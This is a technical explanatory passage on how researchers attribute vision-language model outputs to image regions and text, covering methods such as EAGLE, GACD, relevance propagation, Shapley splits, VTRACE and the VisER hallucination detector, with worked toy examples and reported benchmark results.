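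A separate segmentation model such as SAM 3 outlines whatever a phrase names, without any access to the VLM that wrote the phrase. Its outlines could earn a high Obj-IoU for any VLM's captions, but they would contain no information about how that VLM chose its words.

Fanelli and colleagues compared SAM 3's outlines with TAM's maps for Qwen2-VL-2B's descriptions of 1,000 paintings. For concrete objects, the average overlap was only 0.23, even after excluding the 35 per cent of phrases for which SAM 3 found nothing. TAM's regions were generally coarser, but neither method was consistently better at finding the right figure. As expected, TAM's maps were slightly more concentrated for concrete objects than for descriptions of style. The brightest tenth of the patches held 30 per cent of the total brightness for objects and 26 per cent for style.

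The researchers also tested whether the maps could show when the model had named the wrong artist or title. Neither the spread of a map nor its overall strength distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the map for the invented title "The Kiss" was similar to the others.

Outlines are also limited for studying hallucinations, because an absent object has no outline. Obj-IoU therefore covers only words that name objects in the picture, and a high score does not show what the method does with a hallucinated word.

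### Insertion and deletion curves

Testing faithfulness requires changing the image and measuring the effect on the word's probability. An insertion curve plots this probability as regions are restored to a blank or otherwise degraded picture, starting with the highest-ranked. A deletion curve plots it as regions are removed from the full picture in the same order. If the ranking is right, the probability rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion. The usual summary is the area under each curve, which should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

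Suppose a picture has three equal regions showing a disc, a dog and a lawn, and a method ranks them in that order by how much they support the word "frisbee". The probabilities are invented.

| Regions changed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| disc | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| disc and dog | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| all | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The area is 0.51 for insertion and 0.28 for deletion. If the ranking were reversed to put the lawn first, and the lawn and dog together gave a probability of 0.25, the insertion area would fall to 0.28.

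Li and colleagues reject such tests for VLMs because changing the picture changes the text the model writes. Holding the text fixed, as in the comparison with and without the image, avoids this problem. Liang and colleagues used this approach for object words in captions. In Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the top-ranked 10 per cent of the picture lowered the word's log-probability by an average of 0.87 with raw maps, 0.94 with TAM and 1.21 with ERCR. These drops are equivalent to reducing the probability to 42, 39 and 30 per cent of its original value.

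TAM's nine-point gain in F1-IoU therefore brought only a small improvement in faithfulness for this model. The difference was much larger in InternVL2.5-8B, where the drop was 0.12 with raw maps and 1.07 with TAM. How closely the two kinds of measure agree seems to depend on the model.

The curves also depend on what replaces the missing regions, and the areas under them are weak evidence of which regions support a predictable word. If the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.70 with the image and 0.65 without it, the insertion area can be close to 0.65 under almost any ranking of the regions.

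### Searching for the regions that matter

EAGLE, introduced in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025), shows the model different parts of the picture and measures how the probability of the chosen word changes. It does not use hidden states. It can explain a single token, or a whole sentence by adding up the values for all its tokens.

EAGLE begins by dividing the picture into segments, usually 64, that follow visible edges. For any set of segments S, it calculates two scores with the prompt and prefix held fixed:

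sufficiency(S) = p(word | only S visible)

necessity(S) = 1 − p(word | everything except S visible)

EAGLE searches for sets of image regions with a high combined score for sufficiency and necessity. A set is sufficient if it makes the word likely without the rest of the image, and necessary if removing it makes the word unlikely. Chen and colleagues call the sufficiency score "insight".

With the same three regions, and with the missing probabilities filled in, the first step looks like this:

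| Region | p, only this region | p, all but this region | Sufficiency + necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| disc | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 + 0.75 = 1.25 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 |
| lawn | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.20 + 0.38 = 0.58 |

The disc has the highest sum, so EAGLE selects it. It then tries adding each remaining region to the disc. Disc and dog together score 0.62 + 0.80 = 1.42, while disc and lawn score 0.52 + 0.70 = 1.22, so the dog comes next. The search is greedy, so it takes the best available region at each step and never reconsiders an earlier choice. Trying every possible set would be impractical because 64 segments form more than 10¹⁹ sets. Even the greedy search evaluates 2,080 sets, each once with only that set visible and once with only that set hidden.

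To draw a map, EAGLE gives the first region a score of zero. Each later region gets the previous region's score minus the absolute change in the sum. In the example, adding the dog raised the sum by 0.17 and adding the lawn lowered it by 0.02, so the disc gets 0, the dog −0.17 and the lawn −0.19. The dog and the lawn get nearly equal scores despite their very different effects on the sum, so the order of the regions is easier to interpret than the shading of the map.

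### Accuracy and cost

Chen and colleagues compared EAGLE with TAM and two gradient-based methods, LLaVA-CAM and iGOS++. For whole captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, EAGLE had an insertion area of 0.597, compared with 0.530 for LLaVA-CAM. It also used 16 gigabytes of GPU memory instead of 37, because it does not compute gradients. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that EAGLE's repeated search makes it harder to scale than lighter methods.

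Whole captions include many words that hardly depend on the image. When the researchers kept only tokens that changed by more than 0.2 when the entire image was masked, EAGLE's insertion area was 0.534, compared with 0.412 for the best competing method.

They also tested individual object words and, for these, added the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest point of a map falls inside the human-drawn box or outline of the object. The results in the table use boxes.

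| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.406 | 0.404 | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | iGOS++ | 0.409 | 0.381 | 66% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TAM | 0.386 | 0.416 | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EAGLE | 0.640 | 0.205 | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.417 | 0.477 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | iGOS++ | 0.482 | 0.348 | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TAM | 0.577 | 0.317 | 54% |
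| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EAGLE | 0.811 | 0.213 | 78% |

EAGLE leads on insertion and deletion partly because its search optimises nearly the same quantities that these tests measure. Its sufficiency score is the height of the insertion curve, and its necessity score is one minus the height of the deletion curve. For captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using only one score nearly matched the full method on the corresponding test but did worse on the other. Sufficiency alone achieved an insertion area of 0.698, against 0.701 for the full method, and a deletion area of 0.525, against 0.460 (lower is better). Necessity alone achieved a deletion area of 0.461 and an insertion area of 0.618.

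The results are still useful, because finding regions with a large effect on the word reveals something real about the model. But the curves are weaker evidence for EAGLE than they would be for a method that had not searched for them. The Pointing Game is more independent, since the search never uses the boxes, but it tests only plausibility, and a single bright spot can decide the outcome. That may help explain why TAM does so badly on LLaVA-1.5 here, although its Obj-IoU for that model is about the same as for Qwen2-VL-2B.

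### Removing regions until the error disappears

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to look for the visual causes of hallucinations. They took questions that models had answered wrongly in RePOPE, a version of the yes/no benchmark POPE with corrected labels. The models had denied objects that were present as well as reported absent ones. When a model wrongly answered "Yes", they ran the search for "No", and vice versa. They then removed the regions that seemed to cause the error one by one until the model answered correctly.

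For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this required removing 8 per cent of the regions on average, compared with 48 per cent for iGOS++, the best of the other methods. Removing no more than a tenth of the regions corrected 78 per cent of the errors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 74 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 80 per cent for InternVL3.5-4B.

When LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard, EAGLE traced the answer to a surfboard in the image. InternVL3.5 answered that there was no spoon in a picture where a fork partly covered one, but recognised the spoon once the head of the fork was removed. In both cases, the misleading support seems to have come from the image, so the textual prior alone would not explain the error.

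The percentages are harder to interpret. The search requires the correct answer, so it can only explain errors that are already known. It also has many regions to choose from, and a model that is nearly undecided between "Yes" and "No" may change its answer when any of several regions is removed. A useful control would run the same search on correct answers. If removing a tenth of the regions overturned those just as often, the procedure would mostly show how fragile the answers are.

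### A score for image against prior

EAGLE's map shows which regions matter most for a word, but not whether the image matters much at all. For this, Chen and colleagues propose an influence score. They argue that comparing the word's probability with and without the full image is unreliable, because the probability may rise and then fall again as more of the picture becomes visible. Their score follows the whole sequence, adding regions in the order that EAGLE found:

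influence(word) = Σ [p(word | first r regions) − lowest p(word | first j regions)]

The sum and the lowest value are both taken over r from 1 to the number of regions. A high score is supposed to mean that the word depends on the image, and a low score that it depends on the language prior, because a word unrelated to the image should keep the same probability whatever visual input the model receives.

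The weakness is that the sequence starts with one region already visible, so the minimum never includes the empty image. This objection comes from working through the formula, not from a published experiment. The probabilities in the following table are invented, and the last column shows the score when the minimum includes the empty image.

| Word | No image | 1 region | 2 regions | 3 regions | 4 regions | Influence | With empty image |
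|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs one region | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 3.2 |
| needs no image | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| needs several regions | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A word whose probability jumps from 0.10 to 0.90 as soon as one region appears gets the same score as a word whose probability does not depend on the image. EAGLE makes such cases more likely because it puts the most useful region first. An object that is clearly visible in a single segment could therefore seem to come from the language prior, while an object whose evidence is spread over the image gets a high score.

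The formula in the paper's main text subtracts the lowest probability from each one, but the pseudocode in the supplement subtracts each probability from the highest. The two versions can rank words in opposite orders. For example, a word with probabilities of 0.30, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90 scores 1.8 with the main text's formula and 0.6 with the pseudocode, while a word with 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.90 scores 0.6 and 1.8, respectively. The word that needs only one region scores zero under both formulas.

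Including the empty image would correct that error, but the score would then depend on what replaces the missing image, as the simpler comparison does. The score would also still be positive for some words that the full image makes less likely. For example, if a word's probability starts at 0.50 without the image, then goes through 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 and ends at 0.30 with the full image, its score is 0.6.

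## How can credit be split between image and text?

A map of which image regions influenced a word only compares those regions with one another. Splitting credit between the image and the text is harder because the word often depends on both. Suppose a user asks what colour the bus in a photograph is, and the model answers "red". The model needs the photograph to identify the colour and the question to prompt it to name one, so its behaviour doesn't determine how much credit each should get. In other cases, such as naming the fork beside a plate and a knife, either the image or the text would be enough.

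Credit is also hard to assign to text the model has already generated, because that text may itself have come from the image. For the caption about a chef in a kitchen, a method that examines one generation step at a time credits "kitchen" to the text, while a method that also traces where "chef" came from gives the image at least part of the credit.

### Gradients measure sensitivity

A gradient measures how quickly an output changes when an input changes very slightly. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, use gradients to estimate the influence of the image, the prompt and the generated prefix. Their method, Gradient-based Influence-Aware Constrained Decoding (GACD), computes how sensitive the next-word scores are to every number in a token's vector and adds up the absolute values. The influence of a group is the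 sum over its tokens, and the image ratio is the image's part of the total:

image ratio = influence(image) / [influence(image) + influence(prompt) + influence(prefix)]

On the yes/no questions of POPE, the prompt had more influence than the image in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. InternVL2 had an image ratio above 50 per cent on these questions, but not consistently on other kinds of question or in free descriptions. Within a description by mPLUG-Owl2, punctuation and word endings had low image ratios. Objects had higher ratios at first, but these fell as the text grew longer, and hallucinations tended to occur where the ratio was low.

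They also examined 100 photographs with a chair but no table and 100 with a table but no chair. The model named the missing object in 23.5 per cent of cases. In 31.9 per cent of these errors, the same image token had the most influence on both the real and the invented object. This suggests that the image contributed to some of the errors, although the figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for photographs that contain both objects.

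A gradient measures how sensitive a word's score is to an input, which can differ from how much the input contributes to that score. Suppose the score is 3a + b, where a = 0.1 comes from the image and b = 5 from the text. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the image seems three times as influential. But setting a to zero lowers the score by only 0.3, while setting b to zero lowers it by 5. Wang and colleagues start from an approximation that multiplies each gradient by its input, then leave out the input when they calculate influence. They also take absolute values, which ignore whether the effect is positive or negative, so an image token that makes a word less likely still raises the image ratio.

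Typical ratios differ greatly between models. GACD can end a response early when the image ratio falls below a cutoff, which the researchers set at 2.5 per cent for mPLUG-Owl2 and 25 per cent for InstructBLIP. A ratio of 10 per cent would therefore be high for mPLUG-Owl2 but low for InstructBLIP, so it is risky to read the ratio as an absolute share of credit.

GACD uses the ratio to correct the model during generation. It increases the image's influence until it matches that of the prompt or the prefix, whichever is greater. On the hardest POPE questions, accuracy rose from 72.5 to 84.2 per cent for mPLUG-Owl2 and from 80.9 to 83.5 per cent for LLaVA-1.5, and stayed at 85.8 per cent for InternVL2. LLaVA-1.5 had the lowest image ratio but gained much less than mPLUG-Owl2, which counts against the researchers' argument that models with a lower ratio benefit more. InternVL2 could hardly change,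 because GACD does little when the image already dominates.

The share of LLaVA-1.5 captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 48.8 to 41.0 per cent. Two thirds of this drop appeared only when the researchers added the early-stopping rule, which also cut the average caption from 95.5 to 85.0 tokens. (In a supplementary test, the effect on length was less than one token.) The caption results are therefore weak evidence that the ratio measures grounding.

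### Relevance divides up the score

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues used on translation systems, divides a word's score among the inputs instead of measuring how sensitive the score is to them. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) apply a version adapted to transformers, the type of network these language models are built on.

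Each unit in the network passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 6 received 2 from an image token and 1 from a text token, it passes 4 back to the image token and 2 to the text token. When contributions have opposite signs, an input can receive more relevance than the unit had. If the same unit had received 3 from the image token and −1 from the text token, it would pass back 9 and −3.

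Allouche and Keshet add up the relevance of all image tokens and of all text tokens. They call the image's part of the combined total perceptual utilisation, because they also study models that take sound as input:

perceptual utilisation = relevance(image) / [relevance(image) + relevance(text)]

LLaVA-1.5-7B had a perceptual utilisation of 0.10 on 100 POPE questions about objects that were in the picture. The researchers report that the imbalance tends to be largest when the model answers wrongly.

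They then tried to increase the image's relevance with LIME, a method that adjusts the model's keys and values at each step to move relevance towards the image, with a penalty for changing the next-word probabilities too much. Perceptual utilisation rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is unsurprising because LIME is designed to increase it. More interestingly, the share of the image's relevance that fell inside the object's box also rose, from 0.27 to 0.35, although LIME does not use the box. A version that did use it reached 0.37.

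Average accuracy on POPE's MSCOCO questions rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. Moving relevance towards the image can evidently improve answers, but the gain doesn't show what the right balance is. A question such as "Is there a frisbee in the picture?" contains the object's name and limits the answer to yes or no, so the text would deserve much of the credit even in a model with perfect vision.

Other methods combine gradients with attention. Yuan and colleagues describe one, GLIMPSE, which Guanxi Shen introduced in 2025. GLIMPSE weights attention by gradients, combines the results across layers and sums them over the generated words to identify which parts of the image and prompt support the whole response. An attention sink that barely affects the output has a small gradient, so it gets little credit.

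### Dividing what the sources do together

Masking the inputs seems to be a more direct way to split the credit between image and text. Suppose that masking the image lowers a response's log-probability by 2 nats (a nat is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm), masking the text lowers it by 5, and masking both lowers it by 6. The two separate drops add up to 7 nats, 1 more than the drop from masking both.

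The discrepancy becomes clearer when the same numbers describe what each source adds, starting from nothing:

| The model receives | Log-probability, relative to neither |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| image only | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| text only | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| both | 6 |

The image alone adds 1 nat and the text alone adds 4, which leaves 1 nat that appears only when both are present. Masking either source removes this shared nat, so it is counted in both the 2 nats lost by masking the image and the 5 lost by masking the text.

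Shapley values, which come from game theory, give a rule for dividing it. Each player in a cooperative game receives the average amount that it adds over all the orders in which the players could join. The image adds 1 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. The text adds 4 or 5, an average of 4.5. In terms of the masking costs D:

image = ½ (D_image + D_both − D_text) = ½ (2 + 6 − 5) = 1.5

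text = ½ (D_text + D_both − D_image) = ½ (5 + 6 − 2) = 4.5

The image therefore gets 25 per cent of the credit and the text 75 per cent. They share the joint nat equally because Shapley's method requires that players with equal contributions receive equal amounts. This equal division is a convention, because giving the image 1 nat and the text 5, or the image 2 and the text 4, would fit the same four measurements.

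The image and text can also duplicate each other. Suppose the output's log-probability falls by 1 nat when the image is removed, 3 when the text is removed and 6 when both are removed. The image alone then adds 3 nats and the text alone adds 5. These sum to 8, which is 2 more than the total of 6, so 2 nats are available from either source. The Shapley values are 2 for the image and 4 for the text, which again divides the shared amount equally.

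In information theory, a contribution is synergistic if it needs both sources, redundant if either source could supply it, and unique if only one could. The four measurements give only the difference between synergy and redundancy. If a response has 3 nats of each, the separate effects of masking the image and masking the text add up exactly to the effect of masking both, as they would if the image and the text worked independently.

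The Shapley split can rank words very differently from the image contrast, which measures only what the image adds once the text is present. The probabilities in the table are invented. For "fork", the text includes "a plate, a knife and a". For "red", the text is the question about the bus.

| Word | Neither | Image only | Text only | Both | Image contrast | Image's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
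| "fork" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 41% |
| "red" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 24% |

The Shapley split, unlike the contrast, also includes the order in which the image comes first. In that order, the image raises the probability of "fork" from 0.01 to 0.30. For "red", the text gets 76 per cent of the credit even though only the photograph shows the colour of the bus. The text gets most of this credit because the question calls for a colour.

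A large text share does not necessarily mean that the model guessed from a textual prior. The split depends on what counts as text. Separating the prompt from the prefix would make three players instead of two, so the calculation would need the probability of the response under eight combinations of inputs instead of four.

### Text shares in four models

Parcalabescu and Frank (2025), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, calculate Shapley values by treating each text token and image patch as a player. They extend MM-SHAP, their measure originally for models that score an image-text pair, to models that generate answers. Exact calculation would require all 2^p combinations of p players, so they estimate the values from a random sample of 2p + 1.

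For an answer of several tokens, they put the values for each output token on a common scale and average them. The text share is then

text share = Σ |value| over text tokens / Σ |value| over all tokens

and the image has the rest. The absolute values mean that the share measures how much a source affects the answer in either direction. Suppose one patch has a value of 0.3, another −0.3 and the only text token 0.4. The image share is 60 per cent, although the two patches cancel out. The number of patches can also affect the result. Parcalabescu and Frank match it roughly to the length of the text to give both sources a fair chance, which usually means 36 patches.

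They tested four models with 7 billion parameters each, using 100 examples per dataset. The table shows results, in percentages, for open questions about photographs from the VQA dataset and for a task in which the model chooses between a correct and an incorrect caption.

| Model | VQA accuracy | Text share, answer | Text share, explanation | Caption accuracy | Text share, caption choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
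| BakLLaVA | 72 | 87 | 63 | 99 | 88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39 | 97 | 69 | 100 | 96 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61 | 89 | 84 | 100 | 92 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86 | 85 | 83 | 100 | 87 |

The image shares for VQA answers are thus 13, 3, 11 and 15 per cent. These shares do not measure whether the answers are correct, because the calculation uses only the probability of the model's own answer. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral has nearly the same text share in both tasks, but it answers 39 per cent of the VQA questions correctly and chooses the right caption every time. The shares also do not show whether the image helped, because a patch that misleads the model counts as much as one that informs it.

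The image share rose when the models explained their answers, from 3 to 31 per cent for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Parcalabescu and Frank rule out the explanations' greater length as the cause, because their method keeps the numbers of text tokens and image patches similar. Explanations often describe what is in the picture, so the low image shares for short answers may be a poor guide to the shares for descriptions.

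Gradients, relevance and Shapley values all suggest that text usually influences a model's answers to questions more than the image does. This agreement is less informative than it looks, because all three methods count the question as part of the text. Even a model that took every visual detail from the image would need the question to determine which detail to report.

### Following evidence through earlier words

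The Shapley split treats the image and the text as separate players, but it does not trace text back to the image. Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, combines the split with a way to follow visual evidence through earlier words. It estimates how much each token contributes to each later one, adds up the contributions along all routes from the input to the response, and then adjusts the balance between image and text.

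The direct contributions come from the attention step. At each layer, this step adds an update Δ_j to the hidden state of token j. Let f_i be the vector that a head would add if it gave all its attention to an earlier token i, and let α(j, i) be the weight it actually gives that token. VTRACE subtracts from f_i the mean vector f̄ of all input tokens of the same kind, which are the image tokens if i is an image token and the prompt tokens if it belongs to the prompt. The direct contribution is

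W(i → j) = average over layers of max(0, Σ_heads α(j, i) (f_i − f̄) · Δ_j) / |Δ_j|

The dot product is large if the token's vector is long and points in the same direction as the whole update. An attention sink with a very short value vector would therefore tend to score low.

Subtracting the mean, which Yuan and colleagues call centring, removes what all tokens of the same kind share. Suppose an image has two tokens with equal attention, and their vectors have components of 5 and 7 in the direction of the update. The mean is 6, so the components become −1 and 1, and only the second token gets any credit. This makes differences between patches stand out, but it can discard real evidence. If every patch of a ski slope supports "snow" equally, centring removes that support from all of them.

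VTRACE then divides all direct contributions by the largest one and multiplies them along each path. Suppose the patch over a police officer's cap contributes 0.1 directly to the answer. It also contributes 0.8 to the earlier word "badge", which contributes 0.7 to the answer. The total is

0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.1 + 0.56 = 0.66

In a real response, a patch can reach the answer through hundreds of words and any combination of them. If Ŵ is the table of all scaled direct contributions, then Ŵ² holds the sums over all paths with two links, Ŵ³ those with three, and so on. Since a token can contribute only to later tokens, the series ends, and VTRACE can calculate the whole sum at once:

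R = Ŵ + Ŵ² + Ŵ³ + … = (I − Ŵ)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Finding the contributions to every word of a response took a median of 0.26 seconds. The result is not a percentage, because nothing limits the sum to 1. With a second intermediate word that has the same contributions as "badge", the patch in the example would score 0.1 + 0.56 + 0.56 = 1.22.

The score for each token also takes into account what reaches it from earlier tokens:

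score = (1 + sum of paths into the token) × sum of paths from the token to the response

A prompt token can therefore get credit for information it received from the image. This is one reason the raw totals for image and text are not a fair comparison.

VTRACE therefore sets the balance separately, using the Shapley split. It runs the model with the image masked, with the prompt masked and with both masked, and records the log-probability of the original response each time. In the earlier example, where the log-probability fell by 2, 5 and 6, the image should get 25 per cent of the credit. If the raw scores add up to 10 for the image and 90 for the prompt, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 3, which makes the totals 30 and 90. The ranking of tokens within the image and within the prompt stays the same. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores as they are.

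The generated text stays in place during all these runs, so "text" in this split means only the prompt. The split also covers the whole response, so it cannot show how much the image and the preceding words each contributed to a particular word, such as "frisbee".

### The officer's cap

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the path sum with a real picture of an officer, in which the cap is important evidence for the answer. Among the 176 image patches, the cap ranked 164th by direct contribution. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st. Adding up all paths raised it to 2nd, because the cap also contributed through many weak paths that passed through words such as "wearing" and "badge".

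This is one selected example, but averages show the same tendency. Counting only direct contributions gave the image 0.7 per cent of the credit for the answer. Including paths with up to two links raised this to 1.6 per cent, paths with up to eight links to 6.2 per cent, and all paths to 8.5 per cent. Some increase is expected from the arithmetic, since longer paths reach further back in the sequence and the image comes near the beginning.

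A better test is whether the path sum ranks the inputs more accurately. The researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through questions from six benchmarks and kept each response fixed. They then blurred parts of the image and replaced question words with padding, or restored them, in order of their scores, and recorded insertion and deletion curves for the response. In the joint test, which ranks image and question tokens together, VTRACE had an average insertion area of 0.614, compared with 0.573 for the best competing method on each benchmark. Its average deletion area, where lower is better, was 0.182, compared with 0.222.

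They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Their results for the full method differ slightly from the averages above.

| Version | Joint insertion | Joint deletion | Image-only insertion | Image-only deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 | 0.631 | 0.327 |
| without centring | 0.599 | 0.200 | 0.625 | 0.340 |
| direct contributions only | 0.470 | 0.273 | 0.578 | 0.362 |
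| without Shapley calibration | 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.631 | 0.327 |

Most of VTRACE's performance comes from summing over paths. With direct contributions alone, it did worse in the joint insertion test than IFR, an existing method that also measures direct contributions and averaged 0.536. Summing over paths improved IFR too, so the benefit does not depend entirely on how VTRACE calculates direct contributions.

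The Shapley calibration made little difference, raising joint insertion by 0.008 and lowering joint deletion by 0.013. It cannot affect the image-only tests because it never changes the order of the patches. These results are good evidence that indirect paths help to find important inputs, but they give little evidence on whether the image and text percentages are right. Yuan and colleagues also used a measure that checks the size of the scores as well as their order. VTRACE had a bigger lead on that measure, improving joint insertion by 18.4 per cent and joint deletion by 29.6 per cent, but the results without calibration cover only the order-based measure.

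VTRACE did about as well on wrong answers (joint insertion area of 0.640) as on right ones (0.626). Like MM-SHAP's text shares, its scores measure what influenced a response, whether or not the response is true.

### Text-driven words can still be grounded

The cap shows why a word can be grounded in the image even when the text strongly supports it. If the model writes "badge" because the image shows the officer's uniform, and "badge" then makes the answer likely, the image supports the answer through the text. A score such as VisER, which treats the prefix and the image as competing sources of support, could count this indirect support against grounding.

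The image can influence later words through earlier text in two ways. The hidden state of "badge" may contain visual details that later words can use, as the hidden states of the question's tokens did in the knockout experiments. The image may also have caused the model to write "badge", and that word affects what follows even if its hidden state contains nothing else from the image.

When a researcher masks the image and feeds in the same text, the hidden states lose their visual details, but the word "badge" remains. The image contrast therefore credits the details to the image and the word to the text. VTRACE also covers the hidden states, since its links come from attention. It has no link for the model's choice of a word, so it may still miss some of what the image contributed.

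A path sum is also not a causal effect. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.7 assumes that "badge" passes on what it received from the cap. But "badge" might receive the cap's colour and pass on only the fact that the sentence now mentions police equipment. Both links would then be strong and the path would score 0.56, even though no information about the cap reached the answer.

Averaging over layers creates a similar problem. If "badge" takes in information about the cap only at layer 30, and the answer draws on "badge" only at layer 5, the information arrives too late for the answer to use, but the averaged contributions still combine into a path from the cap to the answer. The links also leave out the feed-forward steps, which can change or remove information between attention steps.

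Insertion and deletion tests are causal, but they change the input and observe the response, so they cannot confirm the route in between. To test the route, a researcher has to intervene on it. They could stop "badge" from attending to the image, to remove the visual details from its hidden state, or replace that word with another, to remove the effect of the model's choice. The attention-blocking experiments on fruit names come close to the first intervention, but they did not isolate the route through a single earlier word.

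## How does a two-sided grounding score work?

VisER, the detector that Hasanebrahimi and colleagues propose, addresses source confounding with a two-sided grounding score that combines two measures of each object mention. Visual Evidence is high if the object suits the scene and the image tokens also point to that object in particular. Visual Reliance is high if the word matches the image tokens better than it matches the words already written. VisER uses the model's hidden states and does not need a second run with the picture removed.

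### Visual Evidence

Visual Evidence starts from GLSim's global similarity, which compares the word's hidden state with that of the last prompt token. Since an absent object can score high if it suits the scene, VisER multiplies the similarity by a gate, a number that depends on what the logit lens finds in the image tokens:

evidence(word) = Σ p_i(word), over all image tokens i

gate(word) = 1 / (1 + e^(−evidence(word) / τ))

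Visual Evidence = similarity × gate

Here p_i(word) is the logit-lens probability of the word at image token i. The scale τ is the average evidence in 100 photographs set aside to compute it. These photographs need no labels, because the average does not depend on which mentions were correct. The gate is 0.5 when a word has no evidence, 0.73 when it has average evidence and 0.88 when it has twice the average. It approaches 1 as the evidence grows.

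### Visual Reliance

Visual Reliance compares two kinds of support. Both use cosine similarities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, written sim⁺ below:

image support = Σ [p_i(word) / Σ p_j(word)] × sim⁺(h_image token i, h_word)

prefix support = average of sim⁺(e_prefix token, e_word) over the 10 most similar prefix tokens

Visual Reliance = image support / (image support + prefix support)

Image support is a weighted average of the image tokens' rescaled similarities. A token counts more if the logit lens gives the word a higher probability there. In the earlier toy picture of a dog, a disc and a lawn, "frisbee" had probabilities of 0.07, 0.72 and 0.24. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.07, 0.70 and 0.23. If the rescaled similarities were 0.6, 0.9 and 0.6, the image support would be 0.81.

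VisER computes prefix support from input embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before the first layer processes them, rather than from hidden states. It compares the object's embedding with that of every token generated before the object and averages the ten highest similarities, or all of them if there are fewer than ten. It excludes prompt tokens.

The final score is a weighted average of the two halves:

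VisER = α × Visual Evidence + (1 − α) × Visual Reliance

### Two mentions worked through

The following table applies the formulas to two mentions with invented values, using α = 0.4, the setting for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Quantity | Grounded mention | Hallucinated mention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the last prompt token | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Evidence, as a multiple of τ | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Gate | 0.88 | 0.55 |
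| Visual Evidence | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Image support | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Prefix support | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Visual Reliance | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| VisER | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The two objects suit the scene equally well, so the similarity alone could not distinguish them. Their final scores differ by about 0.16, and each part of VisER contributes roughly half of that. Visual Reliance has the larger weight, but its two values are closer together.

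### The toothbrush and the ski

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues argue from their toothbrush and ski examples that neither half of the score is enough alone. The false toothbrushes suit the bathroom, so the similarity is high. The sink and its surroundings may also produce some logit-lens evidence for "toothbrush", which keeps the gate fairly open. So Visual Evidence can be high, but Visual Reliance is low because the caption already contains related words.

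The errors are reversed for the false "ski" in the skateboarding picture. Visual Reliance is high because poles and body posture in the image support the word. Visual Evidence is low because the image tokens contain little evidence for a ski in particular.

The researchers show these patterns as bars. The next table uses invented values to reproduce them, and its real object is the grounded mention from the previous table.

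| Mention | Similarity | Evidence / τ | Image support | Prefix support | Visual Evidence | Visual Reliance | VisER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real object | 0.60 | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| "toothbrush" | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| "ski" | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

Visual Evidence alone ranks the toothbrush above the real object, and Visual Reliance alone does the same with the ski. The combined score puts the real object first.

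The ski can have strong image support and almost no evidence, even though both come from the same logit-lens probabilities, because image support uses weights obtained by dividing these probabilities by their sum. If every probability were a hundred times smaller, the weights and the image support would stay the same. Image support measures how well the word matches the image tokens that give it the highest probability, however low that probability is. The amount of evidence affects the score only through the gate.

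Both halves of the score can also be wrong about the same word. Suppose the model mentions the toothbrush early, before any related words, so its prefix support is only 0.55. If the image tokens over the sink also resemble "toothbrush" enough to give an image support of 0.75, its VisER rises to 0.57, slightly above the real object's score.

### What each part adds

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues measured each part's contribution using captions of 500 MSCOCO photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained 1,510 grounded and 416 hallucinated mentions. The table gives the AUROC for separating the two kinds of mention, for both this model and the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B.

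| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity alone | 0.723 | 0.652 |
| Visual Evidence (similarity × gate) | 0.839 | 0.800 |
| Visual Reliance | 0.782 | 0.778 |
| VisER | 0.862 | 0.838 |

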